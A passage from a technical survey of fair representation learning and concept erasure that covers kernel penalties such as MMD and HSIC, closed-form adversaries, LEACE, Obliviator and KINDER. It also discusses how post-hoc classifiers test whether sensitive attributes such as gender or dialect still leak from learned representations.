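Kernels provide such classes. A kernel k(z, z′) scores how similar two representations are, and each kernel comes with a set of functions f and a norm ‖f‖ that grows as the function becomes more jagged. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ²),

where the width σ sets how far apart two points can be and still count as similar. The maximum mean discrepancy is the largest difference between group averages that any function with a norm of at most 1 can produce:

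MMD = max over ‖f‖ ≤ 1 of E[f(Z) | S = 1] − E[f(Z) | S = 0].

The limit on the norm replaces the limit on w. Without it, a sufficiently jagged function could separate two finite samples even if both came from the same distribution. The maximum has an exact formula,

MMD² = E[k(Z₁, Z₁′)] + E[k(Z₀, Z₀′)] − 2 E[k(Z₁, Z₀)],

where Z₁ and Z₁′ belong to two people drawn independently from the group with S = 1, and Z₀ and Z₀′ to two people from the other group. It compares similarity within groups to similarity between them. With the kernel k(z, z′) = zz′, the functions are f(z) = wz with |w| ≤ 1, and MMD² is just d².

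A kernel is characteristic if the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic and zz′ is not. In the earlier example where Z is 0 in one group and +1 or −1 in the other, the linear kernel gives an MMD² of zero. The Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives

½(1 + e⁻²) + 1 − 2e^(−1/2) = 0.355,

so it detects a difference that defeats every linear adversary.

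### The Variational Fair Autoencoder

Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, used the MMD to train a neural encoder. Their encoder receives X and S and outputs a noisy Z, and a conditional decoder reconstructs X from Z and S. The networks minimise

−log p(X | Z, S) + KL(q(Z | X, S) ‖ p(Z)) + λ MMD².

The first two terms are the ordinary loss of a variational autoencoder, and with a conditional decoder they already tend to reduce the information about S in Z. In practice some dependence remains, and the MMD term penalises it directly. All the networks minimise the same loss. The 2018 method of Moyer and colleagues has a similar structure but derives its penalty from mutual information and uses no kernel.

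### HSIC and sensitive variables with many values

The MMD compares only two groups at a time. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) handles any S that has a kernel of its own. It starts from a search over two functions, one applied to Z and one to S, for the pair with the largest covariance:

max over ‖f‖ ≤ 1 and ‖g‖ ≤ 1 of Cov(f(Z), g(S)).

This search also has an exact answer, the largest singular value of the cross-covariance between the kernel features of Z and those of S. HSIC adds up the squares of all the singular values, so it counts every way in which Z and S vary together instead of only the strongest. For a sample of n people, let K be the n × n matrix of similarities between their representations, L the matrix of similarities between their values of S, and H the matrix that subtracts averages. The estimate is

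HSIC ≈ (1/n²) trace(KHLH).

With characteristic kernels for both variables, the population value is zero exactly when Z and S are independent.

When S is a group label, L can contain 1 for two people in the same group and 0 otherwise. HSIC then reduces to

Σₛ p(s)² ‖mₛ − m‖²,

where mₛ is the average of the kernel features in group s and m is the overall average. Five groups need five terms instead of ten pairwise comparisons. With only two groups, of sizes p and 1 − p, the sum is 2p²(1 − p)² MMD². The factor is 0.125 for equal groups but only 0.0045 when one group makes up 5% of the population, so HSIC penalises the same difference about 28 times less. Madras and colleagues made the same complaint about log-loss, and the remedy is the same: weight the groups equally.

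### Width, scale and batch size

The guarantee for characteristic kernels applies to exact population values. With a real sample, the width of the kernel determines what the penalty can detect. In the example above, widening the kernel from σ = 1 to σ = 10 lowers MMD² from 0.355 to 0.00007, although S can still be predicted perfectly from Z. If the kernel is much narrower than the gaps between points, the similarity between any two people is effectively zero. The usual estimate of MMD² for groups of n people is then 2/n whatever the encoder does, so it provides no gradient.

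If the kernel width σ is fixed, the encoder can lower the HSIC penalty almost to zero by shrinking Z, while I(Z;S) stays the same. Dividing every Z by 10 has exactly the same effect as making the kernel ten times wider. An encoder can similarly make a weak adversary fail by rearranging Z. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) use this scaling effect to prove that no formula converts HSIC into mutual information. They prevent the encoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking Z by scaling every representation to length 1 and resetting σ in each batch to the median distance between points.

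Batch size matters because the matrix K compares every pair of people in a batch. K has about 268 million entries for one of Simai and colleagues' batches of 16,384 people. Smaller batches need less computation but give noisier estimates, especially when S has many values. If S is one of 1,000 equally common identities, a batch of 128 people contains on average only eight pairs who share an identity.

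Random Fourier features avoid the large matrix. They replace the kernel with M cosines of random frequency and phase,

φⱼ(z) = √(2/M) cos(ωⱼ·z + bⱼ),

chosen so that φ(z)·φ(z′) is close to k(z, z′) on average. The cost then grows in proportion to the batch. In theory the approximation gives up the main advantage of a characteristic kernel, since M averages cannot determine a whole distribution. In practice the loss seems small. Simai and colleagues trained with the exact and approximate versions at three batch sizes on three datasets. Accuracy for Y minus accuracy for S differed by at most 1.9 percentage points at matched settings, and neither version was consistently better. At the largest batch size the exact version took eight times as long.

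### Adversaries with a closed-form solution

HSIC measures covariance and does not predict anything. A formula can also give the error of an adversary that does predict S, provided that the adversary is a regression. Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti (2019), in *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning*, studied the game in which the encoder, the predictor and the adversary are all linear and the loss is squared error. Suppose the coordinates of X are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Write c_S for the vector of covariances between X and S, and P for the projection onto the directions of X that Z keeps. The best adversary's error is

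Var(S) − ‖P c_S‖²,

and the best predictor's error is Var(Y) − ‖P c_Y‖². The encoder should therefore keep directions close to c_Y and avoid those close to c_S. If the two vectors are 60 degrees apart, an encoder that drops the direction c_S completely still keeps 75% of the variance in Y that a linear predictor could explain from X.

When users set a weight λ between 0 and 1 on hiding S, the encoder must minimise λ‖P c_S‖² − (1 − λ)‖P c_Y‖². The solution is to keep the eigenvectors of

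λ c_S c_Sᵀ − (1 − λ) c_Y c_Yᵀ

that have negative eigenvalues. This also settles how many dimensions Z should have, which designers of neural encoders usually choose by trial and error. The number matters, because an adversary can undo a linear encoder that keeps as many dimensions as X. Although the problem is neither convex nor differentiable, Sadeghi and colleagues give its global optimum as a formula, so the result depends on no random seed and no schedule of alternating steps. They extend it to nonlinear encoders by using kernel features of X, but the adversary that receives Z remains linear.

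Their second version gives up the global optimum to allow stronger players. In Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti (2021), in *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers*, the encoder is a deep network, while the predictor and the adversary are kernel ridge regressions, which fit a smooth nonlinear function and penalise large coefficients. For each batch, a formula gives the best adversary's penalised error. Let κᵢ and uᵢ be the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the kernel matrix after centring, s the vector of centred values of S, and γ the penalty on coefficients. The error is

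(1/n) Σᵢ [nγ / (κᵢ² + nγ)] (uᵢ·s)².

Each eigenvector is a pattern across the people in the batch, and smooth patterns have large eigenvalues κᵢ. If part of S follows a pattern with a large κᵢ, the bracket is close to zero and the adversary predicts that part almost perfectly. With a linear kernel for S, HSIC is (1/n²) Σᵢ κᵢ (uᵢ·s)², which weights the same patterns by κᵢ. A part of S that follows a pattern with a small κᵢ therefore adds little to HSIC, but the ridge adversary still predicts nearly all of it as long as κᵢ² is well above nγ.

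The encoder raises this error by ordinary gradient descent through the formula, without alternating between encoder and adversary updates. Sadeghi and colleagues report that training converged three to five times faster than with trained adversaries. They also prove that an encoder trained against approximate adversaries cannot achieve both lower task error and higher adversary error than one trained against exact adversaries. The proof assumes that the encoder reaches its global minimum, but a deep encoder reaches only a local one. The errors of both encoders are also measured with the same kernel regressions, so the result doesn't cover adversaries outside that class. Computation grows as the cube of the batch size, compared with the cube of the whole dataset's size for the 2019 kernel method.

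### Maximal correlation for a continuous S

Regression also cannot detect some kinds of dependence when S is continuous. Suppose S is a person's age minus the average age, distributed symmetrically around zero, and Z is |S|. Among people with the same Z, half are older than average and half are younger by the same amount, so their average S is zero. A regression that predicts S from Z therefore finds no relationship, even though Z gives each person's distance from the average age.

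HSIC detects this dependence because it transforms S as well as Z. Maximal correlation, also named after Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi, does so without a kernel:

ρ*(Z, S) = max over f and g of the correlation between f(Z) and g(S).

It runs from 0, which means independence, to 1. In the age example, f(z) = z² and g(s) = s² give a correlation of 1. Unlike HSIC, the measure does not depend on the scale of Z.

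When Z and S each take only a few values, the maximal correlation ρ* is the second-largest singular value of the matrix with entries p(z, s)/√(p(z)p(s)). In the running example, where Z agrees with S 70% of the time, the matrix has 0.7 on the diagonal and 0.3 elsewhere. Its singular values are 1 and 0.4, so ρ* is 0.4, the same as the largest parity gap.

For continuous variables the search has no such shortcut. Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, avoid the search by penalising an upper bound on ρ*², the χ² divergence between the joint distribution and the distribution under independence. This divergence is the sum of the squares of all the singular values except the largest, so it is at least ρ*². They estimate it by smoothing the data into a density. This works for a model's single output, the case they treat, but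 density estimates get worse quickly as dimensions are added, and Z may have hundreds.

*Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses neural networks for f and g and trains them to raise the correlation while the encoder lowers it, which brings back the trained adversary. The functions need some restriction in any case, because a lookup table would give a maximal correlation of 1 in any sample where everyone has a different Z. Kernel methods get their formula by restricting f and g to smooth functions, whereas a neural network's size and training limit which functions it can find.

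### Linear erasure by game and by formula

Many users work with representations from a large pretrained model that they cannot retrain. X is then itself a representation, and the encoder is a transformation applied to it afterwards. Concept erasure usually refers to this setting. Its linear version is a clear example of how a formula can replace the game between encoder and adversary.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set up the game. The encoder is a projection P that removes a small number of directions from X, and the adversary is a linear classifier with weights w:

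max over P, min over w, of the average log-loss of w·PX as a predictor of S.

A mixture of two projections is generally not a projection, so the set of projections is not convex, which makes gradient steps awkward. The method, R-LACE, lets P be any such mixture, alternates gradient steps between the two players, and converts the result back into a projection.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, start from the condition for success instead. Linear guardedness holds exactly when the groups have equal means, so there is no need to train a classifier to test it. Among all the linear transformations (with a constant shift) that equalise the means, LEACE picks the one that changes X least in mean squared distance. For two groups with difference in means δ, overall mean μ and overall covariance Σ, it is

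r(x) = x − δ [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

Suppose X has two coordinates, each with variance 2, and their covariance is 1. The two groups are equal in size and have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0). An ordinary projection along δ would set the first coordinate to zero, a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second, which is half the second coordinate. This reduces the mean squared change to 1.5 and still gives both groups equal means. The map can be applied to new people without knowing their S.

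LEACE's formula is also much faster than R-LACE. In *KINDER*, Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) fitted both methods to representations of intensive-care records, which took 217 seconds for R-LACE and 1.4 seconds for LEACE.

### Kernel features before erasure

LEACE solves its problem exactly, but it only prevents linear predictors from recovering S. If X is 0 in one group and ±1 with equal probability in the other, the group means are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing, even though X still reveals the group. Kernelised versions of R-LACE and other linear methods extend linear erasure by computing nonlinear features of X and then erasing S linearly from those.

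The same example shows why it fails. With the features (X, X²), the group with X = 0 becomes (0, 0) and the other group becomes (1, 1) or (−1, 1), so the means now differ in the second coordinate. LEACE replaces that coordinate with a constant and leaves the first one alone, because the two are uncorrelated. The erased representation still contains X, so an adversary can recover S by squaring it again.

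*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) makes this argument in general terms. Linear erasure in a kernel's feature space protects only against adversaries that are linear in that space. It would give full independence only if the features were approximately Gaussian. Protecting against nonlinear adversaries requires applying the kernel to the encoder's output, as an MMD or HSIC penalty does, because the adversary fits its nonlinear function to Z after encoding.

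### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, sets up the problem in that order. Its encoder ε has parameters θ, and the aim is

min over θ, max over f and g, of Cov(f(ε(X)), g(S)).

HSIC replaces the inner search. The outer problem has no formula, because the kernel acts on the output of a nonlinear encoder. The loss also needs a reason to keep useful information, and Obliviator uses HSIC for this too. In each round the encoder minimises

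HSIC(Z, S) − τ_Y HSIC(Z, Y) − τ_X HSIC(Z, X) − τ_R HSIC(Z, R),

where X is the original pretrained representation, R is the version that enters the current round, and the three τ are weights. Without task labels, the term with Y drops out. The terms with X and R are useful even when Y is available. HSIC adds all forms of dependence into one number, so training can sacrifice a weak but useful one if only the term with Y protects it, and the same information may show up more strongly in X or R.

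Each round has two steps:

1. Train a small network, with one hidden layer of 256 units, to minimise the loss above.
2. Among smooth functions of its output Z that have no covariance with any function of S, find those that vary most strongly with R, X and Y. Their values become the input R for the next round.

The second step has an exact solution. Restricting the search to functions with no covariance with S removes a few directions from the feature space of Z, and the leading eigenvectors of a matrix then give the best remaining functions. This is the kernel-linear erasure that fails on its own, because several new coordinates together may still reveal S even though each has the same average in every group. Obliviator uses it to make useful information easier for the next encoder to keep, and does not rely on it for erasure.

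The rounds are essential. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder on the same loss, with one or four hidden layers, accuracy for both gender and profession fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated before S was gone. Replacing the adversary with a formula therefore does not alone make training stable, because the loss still has competing terms and the encoder is still non-convex. The last part of the erasure is the slowest. On Bias in Bios, with BERT representations and no task labels, a full run took about eight minutes, two thirds of which was spent lowering a post-hoc adversary's accuracy from 60% to chance.

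In theory, no information about S remains when HSIC is zero, but Obliviator minimises an estimate of HSIC based on a finite sample and 1,500 to 6,000 random features. Narrower kernels erased more aggressively, which Akbari and colleagues attribute to the penalty reacting to chance patterns in the sample. Results were otherwise similar over a wide range of kernel widths.

### A conditional autoencoder with an HSIC penalty

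Simai and colleagues accept HSIC for measuring how much information about S remains to be removed, but not for measuring how much information about X is kept. With characteristic kernels, HSIC is zero exactly when mutual information is zero, so minimizing it is a sound way to remove S. When HSIC is not zero, its size depends on the kernel and on the scale of Z, so a larger HSIC between Z and X does not mean that Z retains more information about X.

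They measure retention by reconstruction instead. An encoder maps X to 512 numbers, a conditional decoder receives Z and S and outputs X̂, and both networks minimise

‖X − X̂‖² + λ HSIC(Z, S).

There are no task labels, rounds or eigenvectors. The conditional decoder is the same device that Moyer and colleagues used in 2018, and so is the reasoning behind it. Setting I(Z;S) to zero in their identity gives

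I(X;Z) = H(X | S) − H(X | Z, S),

which Simai and colleagues derive independently of that paper. Since H(X | S) is fixed, an encoder that hides S keeps the most information when X is as predictable as possible from Z and S. An HSIC penalty works with a deterministic encoder, so it does not need the noise that Moyer and colleagues' bound requires. The loss resembles that of the Variational Fair Autoencoder, but without the noise and the KL term. Simai and colleagues say that their contribution is the analysis rather than a new way to enforce independence.

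Their main theorem assumes that X = f(U, S), where U is everything in X other than the sensitive variable, f never maps two different pairs to the same X, and U is independent of S. If Z is independent of S and the decoder reconstructs X perfectly, then

I(X;Z) = H(X | S) = H(U),

and no other deterministic representation that is independent of S contains more information about X. The proof takes two steps from the identity above. Perfect reconstruction makes H(X | Z, S) zero. Once S is known, X and U determine each other, so H(X | S) equals H(U | S), which is H(U) by independence.

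Simai and colleagues describe these conditions as sufficient for perfect nonlinear guardedness. But one of the conditions is that Z and S are independent, so the theorem shows that other information need not be lost when S is removed, not that training removes S. For imperfect training, they bound the error in recovering U by a multiple of the reconstruction error, but they give no bound on leakage when HSIC is small but nonzero.

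The claim about retention applies only to someone who knows S. If U and S are independent fair coin flips and Z is their exclusive-or, then Z is independent of S, and a decoder that has both Z and S recovers U perfectly, so every condition of the theorem holds. But a user who receives only Z learns nothing about U. A further theorem rules this out by assuming that no relabelling of U's values leaves its distribution unchanged. A fair coin violates this assumption because swapping heads and tails leaves its distribution the same, whereas a coin that lands heads 70% of the time satisfies it. Under that assumption, Z must encode U in the same way in every group, and changing the S given to the decoder produces the representation that the same U would have in another group. Simai and colleagues use this to steer language models, for example away from toxic text.

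The assumption that U is independent of S is often false. Occupation and gender are related in Bias in Bios, so the rest of a biography carries some information about gender. Simai and colleagues ran a simulation with a three-dimensional U and four groups, increasing the dependence between S and the first coordinate of U from none to complete determination. At every level, a new classifier predicted S from Z with about 25% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing. The other two coordinates of U remained almost perfectly recoverable from Z, while the first became gradually harder to recover. A good method should fail in this way, because only the first coordinate conflicts with hiding S. The simulation also drew U from a symmetric Gaussian distribution, which violates the assumption about relabelling, yet the encoder still did not learn a useless code. Consistent codes may simply be easier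 for networks to learn, although a simulation with three hidden variables is much simpler than text.

### KINDER

Mogharabin and colleagues use a layer instead of a penalty. The layer fits between an encoder and the rest of a model, either during training or afterwards. It computes random Fourier features of the encoder's output, keeps a running average of these features for each group, and projects out the directions in which the group averages differ. With G groups, there are at most G − 1 such directions. Later layers receive the remaining features as the representation Z. The projection comes from a singular value decomposition, so the method requires no inner search or change to the task loss.

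This basic version equalises only the averages of the features, so it is another case of kernel-linear erasure. Suppose again that the encoder outputs 0 in one group and ±1 in the other, which gives three points in the feature space. Projecting out the difference between the group averages moves the point for 0 to the midpoint of the points for +1 and −1, but those two generally remain apart. One group is then at the midpoint and the other at the two ends, so a nonlinear adversary still recovers S perfectly.

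Higher-order versions address this by comparing more than averages. The second-order version also removes directions in which the groups' covariances differ. In the example, that direction is the line between the two end points, so removing it maps all three points to one and no information about S remains. For higher orders, the method compares summaries of the distribution along random directions, because the full set of higher moments would be too large to store.

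One theorem states that the chosen summaries are equal across groups after the projection, which holds because the projection removes every difference between them. A corollary concludes that Z is fully independent of S if equal summaries imply equal distributions. The corollary depends almost entirely on that condition, which a few moments of a high-dimensional distribution rarely satisfy. A separate theorem establishes full independence, but only when each group's representation is a linear transformation (with a shift) of the same hidden variable W, which is independent of S. If one group's representation is W and the other's is 2W, the groups differ along every direction that W uses, so the projection that equalises them removes all of W.

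Choosing the summaries in KINDER amounts to choosing an adversary, although Mogharabin and colleagues present the method as independent of that choice, unlike R-LACE or LEACE. The basic version makes the same choice as a linear adversary in feature space. The researchers pick the order, from one to five, by how well the model performs its task on validation data, so the selected version may not hide S well. The training loss also doesn't discourage the encoder from passing on information about S in a form that the projection misses, and doing so lowers the loss if S helps to predict Y.

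## How can anyone tell that the information is gone?

While an encoder trains against an adversary, the adversary's accuracy usually falls towards chance. This is weak evidence that Z has lost its information about S, because an encoder can make one particular adversary fail without removing the information. A low value of a direct penalty such as HSIC can also be misleading, because an encoder can lower HSIC just by shrinking Z.

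The standard test therefore separates measurement from training:

1. Freeze the encoder and compute Z for everyone.
2. Train new classifiers to predict S from Z. They should be of several kinds, and some should be stronger than the training adversary.
3. Measure their balanced accuracy on people who played no part in training the encoder or the new classifiers.
4. Compare the best result with chance, and with the accuracy of similar classifiers that receive X itself.

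The last comparison guards against weak tests, since a classifier that cannot predict S from X is unlikely to predict it from Z. Even a careful test gives only a lower bound on leakage. A post-hoc adversary that predicts S well from Z shows that Z leaks, but if it predicts badly, a better adversary might still succeed.

### Elazar and Goldberg's experiment

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that the training adversary and a post-hoc adversary can lead to quite different conclusions about whether the information is gone. They used tweets from Dial, with dialect as a stand-in for race, and from PAN16, which has tweets by 436 people of known gender and age. Y was either the sentiment of a tweet, judged by its emojis, or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They deleted the emojis and mentions from the text so that the encoder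 had to infer Y from the other words. Each collection had about 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing. The tweets were balanced, so Y carried no information about S and a random guess at S was right half the time.

The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a tweet word by word, trained through gradient reversal against an adversary with one hidden layer. A post-hoc adversary with the same architecture was then trained on the frozen encoder's output for the same tweets, so it had no advantage in size or data. For dialect and sentiment, the training adversary was right 49.0% of the time and the post-hoc adversary 56.0%. The table gives the accuracy for S in per cent.

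| S and task | Predicted directly from the text | From Z, no adversary in training | From Z, adversary in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect, sentiment | 83.9 | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Dialect, mentions | 83.9 | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Gender, mentions | 67.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Age, mentions | 64.8 | 59.4 | 57.3 |

With 10,000 balanced test tweets, the standard error is about half a percentage point, so chance does not explain these results. By the identity in the first section, an accuracy of 56.0% means someone could build a classifier on Z with a parity gap of 0.12, and an accuracy of 63.1% means the gap could be 0.26. Adversarial training removed some information, but the amount varied. The post-hoc adversary's improvement over guessing fell from 14.5 percentage points to 6.0 for dialect and sentiment, but only from 10.1 to 8.5 for gender.

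One possible explanation for the leakage is overfitting, in which the encoder hides S in the training tweets but not in new ones. Elazar and Goldberg checked this by training post-hoc adversaries on 90% of the training tweets and testing them on the other 10%. Accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%, so S was still present in tweets that the encoder had trained on. On another 166,000 tweets that the encoder had not seen, accuracy for dialect rose from 56.0% to 59.7%, so testing on tweets it had trained on had understated the leakage.

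Elazar and Goldberg also looked for the source of the leakage. They found distinctive words such as "Naw" and "Bestfrand" in tweets that at least nine of ten post-hoc adversaries classified correctly. These words were rarer in the training data than words from tweets that divided the adversaries evenly, which suggests that training had few opportunities to remove their influence. But when they combined word vectors from one encoder with the LSTM from another, most of the leakage came from the LSTM, so rare words were only part of the problem.

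Strengthening the training adversary sometimes reduced leakage. The experiments widened its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, varied its weight in the loss, and used up to ten adversaries at once. For the sentiment task with dialect as the sensitive variable, widening the adversary did not reduce leakage, two adversaries increased it slightly, and five lowered the post-hoc adversary's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%. The lowest post-hoc accuracy for gender was 54.1%, with five adversaries. For age it was 53.2%, with the adversary's weight raised to 5, which also lowered task accuracy by 3.5 points. The sentiment model learned nothing at that weight or with ten adversaries.

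S and Y were then correlated, so that 80% of the tweets with each sentiment label came from one dialect group. The post-hoc adversary's accuracy was 60.6% with the standard training adversary and between 63.8% and 69.4% with wider ones. Evidently, a larger training adversary is not always more effective.

### Post-hoc adversaries of a different kind

A post-hoc adversary can miss information about S if it has the same architecture as the training adversary. Balunović and colleagues tested three published adversarial methods on Adult, first with the kind of network used in training, and then with a larger network or a simple preprocessing of Z. Accuracy at predicting S rose from 50.0% to 85.2% for Roy and Boddeti's entropy game, from 72.1% to 84.6% for Madras and colleagues' method, and from 66.7% to 74.5% for a method called adversarial forgetting. The entropy game's 50.0% had looked like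 a perfect score but was 35 points too low. Published scores for the same method can therefore conflict simply because researchers tested it with different adversaries.

Preprocessing Z cannot add information about S, by the data-processing inequality. It can only make existing information easier to use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* illustrates the difference with encrypted messages. An intercepted message may have high mutual information with an opponent's plans, but it is useless to someone who cannot decrypt it. For a class V of predictors, the usable information about S in Z is

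I_V(Z → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S | Z),

where H_V(S) is the lowest average log-loss that any predictor in V can reach without seeing Z, and H_V(S | Z) is the lowest with Z. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the idea to representations: one that encodes a variable in a highly nonlinear way can have high mutual information with it but little usable information. Decryption raises usable information, and so can rescaling Z. A measurement of leakage is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which classifiers the researchers tried and how they prepared the data.

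### When high accuracy is misleading

High accuracy in predicting S from Z can also be hard to interpret. Suppose S and Y agree for 80% of people and Z contains only Y. A classifier that guesses S = Y is right 80% of the time. This counts as leakage if the goal is overall independence, but not if the goal is independence within label classes.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, base a broader criticism on this problem. They want to remove only the features of Z that S causes and keep those merely correlated with it. They call a classifier that predicts S from Z a probe. In one experiment, Y was whether the second of two sentences contradicts the first, and S was whether the second contains a negation such as "never". After adversarial training, the probe's accuracy stopped falling at a level that depended on how often S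 and Y agreed. This would have happened if the training had removed exactly the right features, but it could also have happened if the training had not.

A probe's accuracy can't always show whether an encoder has stopped using the sensitive variable S. Under assumptions that include linear encoders and classifiers, it can be proved that some encoder that still uses S's own features gives the probe the same accuracy as the ideal encoder. It also separates the values of Y by a wider margin, so training can select it over the ideal one.

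Another of their results is that a probe may rely on task features even when doing so doesn't improve its accuracy. Suppose Z has two coordinates, a from the sensitive variable and b from the task. Two people with S = 1 are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two with S = −1 are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The sign of a alone predicts S perfectly, with the closest points 1 away from the boundary. The sign of a + b also predicts S perfectly, but every point is 1.41 away from the boundary. A classifier that maximises the distance from the boundary to the closest points therefore gives b as much weight as a.

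This affects methods that find the direction a probe uses and project it out. In the example, doing so would also damage the task feature b. Kumar and colleagues repeatedly applied such a projection to classifiers that had never used S. On the sentence pairs, accuracy for Y fell to chance whenever S and Y were correlated. Such a fall therefore doesn't show that the original classifier relied on S, although some researchers interpret it that way.

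As an alternative, Kumar and colleagues measure what a classifier of Y actually uses. They take the people for whom the usual relationship between S and Y fails, and calculate

|1 − A / A*|,

where A is the classifier's accuracy on those people and A* is the accuracy of a similar classifier trained only on data with a single value of S. If A is 60% and A* is 80%, the score is 0.25. Adversarial training lowered this score on the sentence pairs but left it well above zero, and on two sets of tweets it made no significant difference.

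Kumar and colleagues object that Elazar and Goldberg counted any recoverable information about S as a failure, although a classifier may not use everything in Z. That objection makes sense if one controls the final classifier, but it is much weaker when an organisation releases Z and cannot control which features other people will use. A correlation between S and Y cannot explain Elazar and Goldberg's results either, because their main dataset was balanced, and in the experiment where S and Y were related, they still trained and tested the post-hoc adversary on balanced tweets. When balancing is impossible, testing separately among people with the same Y serves the same purpose.

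### Eight methods on six datasets

In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato and colleagues ran the largest test of frozen encoders. They compared eight methods on Adult, German credit, a bank marketing dataset, COMPAS (records of people arrested in the United States, with reoffending as Y) and census records from Alaska and Hawaii. They chose those two states because nonlinear models predicted S from X much better than linear ones did, which should make S harder to remove.

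The study used 15 random splits of the data for each method and dataset, each keeping a third of the people for testing. For each split, 100 combinations of settings were searched, and the model was then trained with 11 weights on its fairness term, from 0 to 1. This took about 225,000 model fits. Automated machine learning (AutoML), software that tries many kinds of model and settings, was then used to find the classifier that best predicted S from each frozen representation. This took about 110,000 fits for 7,920 encoders, or roughly 14 per encoder.

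The methods' decisions about Y were about equally fair at similar levels of accuracy. The methods differed much more in how well AutoML could predict S for the held-out people.

| How the method removes S | Encoder's output | S from Z at high fairness weights |
|---|---|---|
| Per-neuron mutual information | Random bits | Near chance |
| Per-neuron mutual information | Quantised, no randomness | Near chance |
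| MMD, in the Variational Fair Autoencoder | Noisy | Near chance |
| Moyer and colleagues' information bound | Noisy | Near chance |
| Adversary with gradient reversal | Deterministic | Often well above chance |
| MMD, in an ordinary network | Deterministic | Often well above chance |
| Zemel and colleagues' prototypes | Deterministic in the software used | Often well above chance |
| Invertible networks with one coordinate set to zero | Deterministic | Often well above chance |

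The division is between deterministic encoders with continuous outputs and encoders whose outputs are noisy or quantised (limited to a few values). It is not between adversarial and non-adversarial methods, since three of the four leaky methods have no adversary and MMD appears on both sides. Only one of the eight methods is adversarial, so the experiment provides little evidence about adversarial training in general.

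Fair decisions did not reliably indicate low leakage. On COMPAS, gradient reversal gave the best combination of accuracy and fairness of any method, but AutoML could still predict S from its representations. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that when S and Y are correlated, a classifier that predicts Y poorly will also treat the groups more equally. Its decisions can then look fair even if Z contains a lot of information about S.

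The study's design may have put some methods at a disadvantage. Cerrato and colleagues chose each model's settings by its accuracy on Y with the fairness weight at zero, then changed only that weight. Adversarial training is sensitive to its settings, so a search that also took leakage into account might have found better ones.

### Does a deterministic network preserve all the information?

Cerrato and colleagues explain the leaky encoders with a theorem. An injective function never gives two different inputs the same output. Sigmoid and tanh, two common activation functions, are injective. The theorem states that if a deterministic network uses an injective activation function, then

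I(Z;S) = I(X;S)

at every layer, no matter how the network was trained. The proof is short. If every x has its own z, then Z is just a new set of names for the values of X. Hence H(Z) = H(X) and H(Z, S) = H(X, S), and the mutual information must be the same.

The proof needs a stronger condition than the theorem states, because a layer's weights can merge inputs even if its activation function cannot. For example, if X consists of S and an unrelated bit U, and the encoder gives S a weight of zero, then Z contains no information about S. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) makes the more careful claim that when X takes finitely many values, networks of this kind are injective for almost all weights. The exceptions include a weight of exactly zero but not one of 0.000001.

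The theorem can also fail for ordinary weights when X is continuous and Z has fewer dimensions. Let S be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let A be S plus standard normal noise, and let U be an independent standard normal variable. The encoder receives A and U and outputs

Z = tanh(U + 0.1A).

Even with unlimited numerical precision, the best possible guess of S from X is right 84% of the time, but the best possible guess from Z is right only 54% of the time. I(X;Z) is necessarily infinite here, but that does not imply that Z has kept the information about S.

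For a finite dataset, the theorem holds for almost all weights, but its practical meaning is limited. The lookup table described earlier can recover S for everyone in the dataset but not for new people, and AutoML had to make predictions for new people. Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge that the information may become harder to extract as training moves the groups closer together, and that computers have finite precision. A standard 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, so 1 and 1.000000001 are stored as the same number, and a computed sigmoid returns exactly 1 for large enough inputs.

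The theorem does not apply to the activation function ReLU, which is not injective because it replaces every negative number with zero. If injectivity were the main cause of leakage, switching to ReLU should help. Cerrato and colleagues tried this with gradient reversal, and AutoML's ability to predict S stayed roughly constant as the fairness weight increased, so the failures of adversarial training described earlier are a more likely explanation there. The experiment is still good evidence that these deterministic encoders leaked, but the theorem does not show that every deterministic encoder must leak in a way that people can exploit.

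The same theory explains why some direct measurements of mutual information are unreliable. One common technique sorts each neuron's output into bins and counts how many inputs fall into each bin. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that such estimates can fall during training even though the true I(X;Z) is constant or infinite. The estimate depends on bin width, so a low value does not show that the encoder has removed the information, which finer bins might still reveal.

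### A guarantee from known densities

Testing a finite number of classifiers cannot rule out a better one. Guaranteeing that no adversary can exceed a given score requires knowing the best possible adversary's score, or an upper bound on it. That score depends on how probable each representation z is in each group, which nobody can calculate for an ordinary neural encoder.

Balunović and colleagues avoid this obstacle with normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that transform probability densities in a way a formula can track. They train one flow for each group. If p_s(x) is the density of X in group s and f_s is that group's flow, the density of Z in the group is

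p_s(f_s⁻¹(z)) × |det ∂f_s⁻¹(z)/∂z|.

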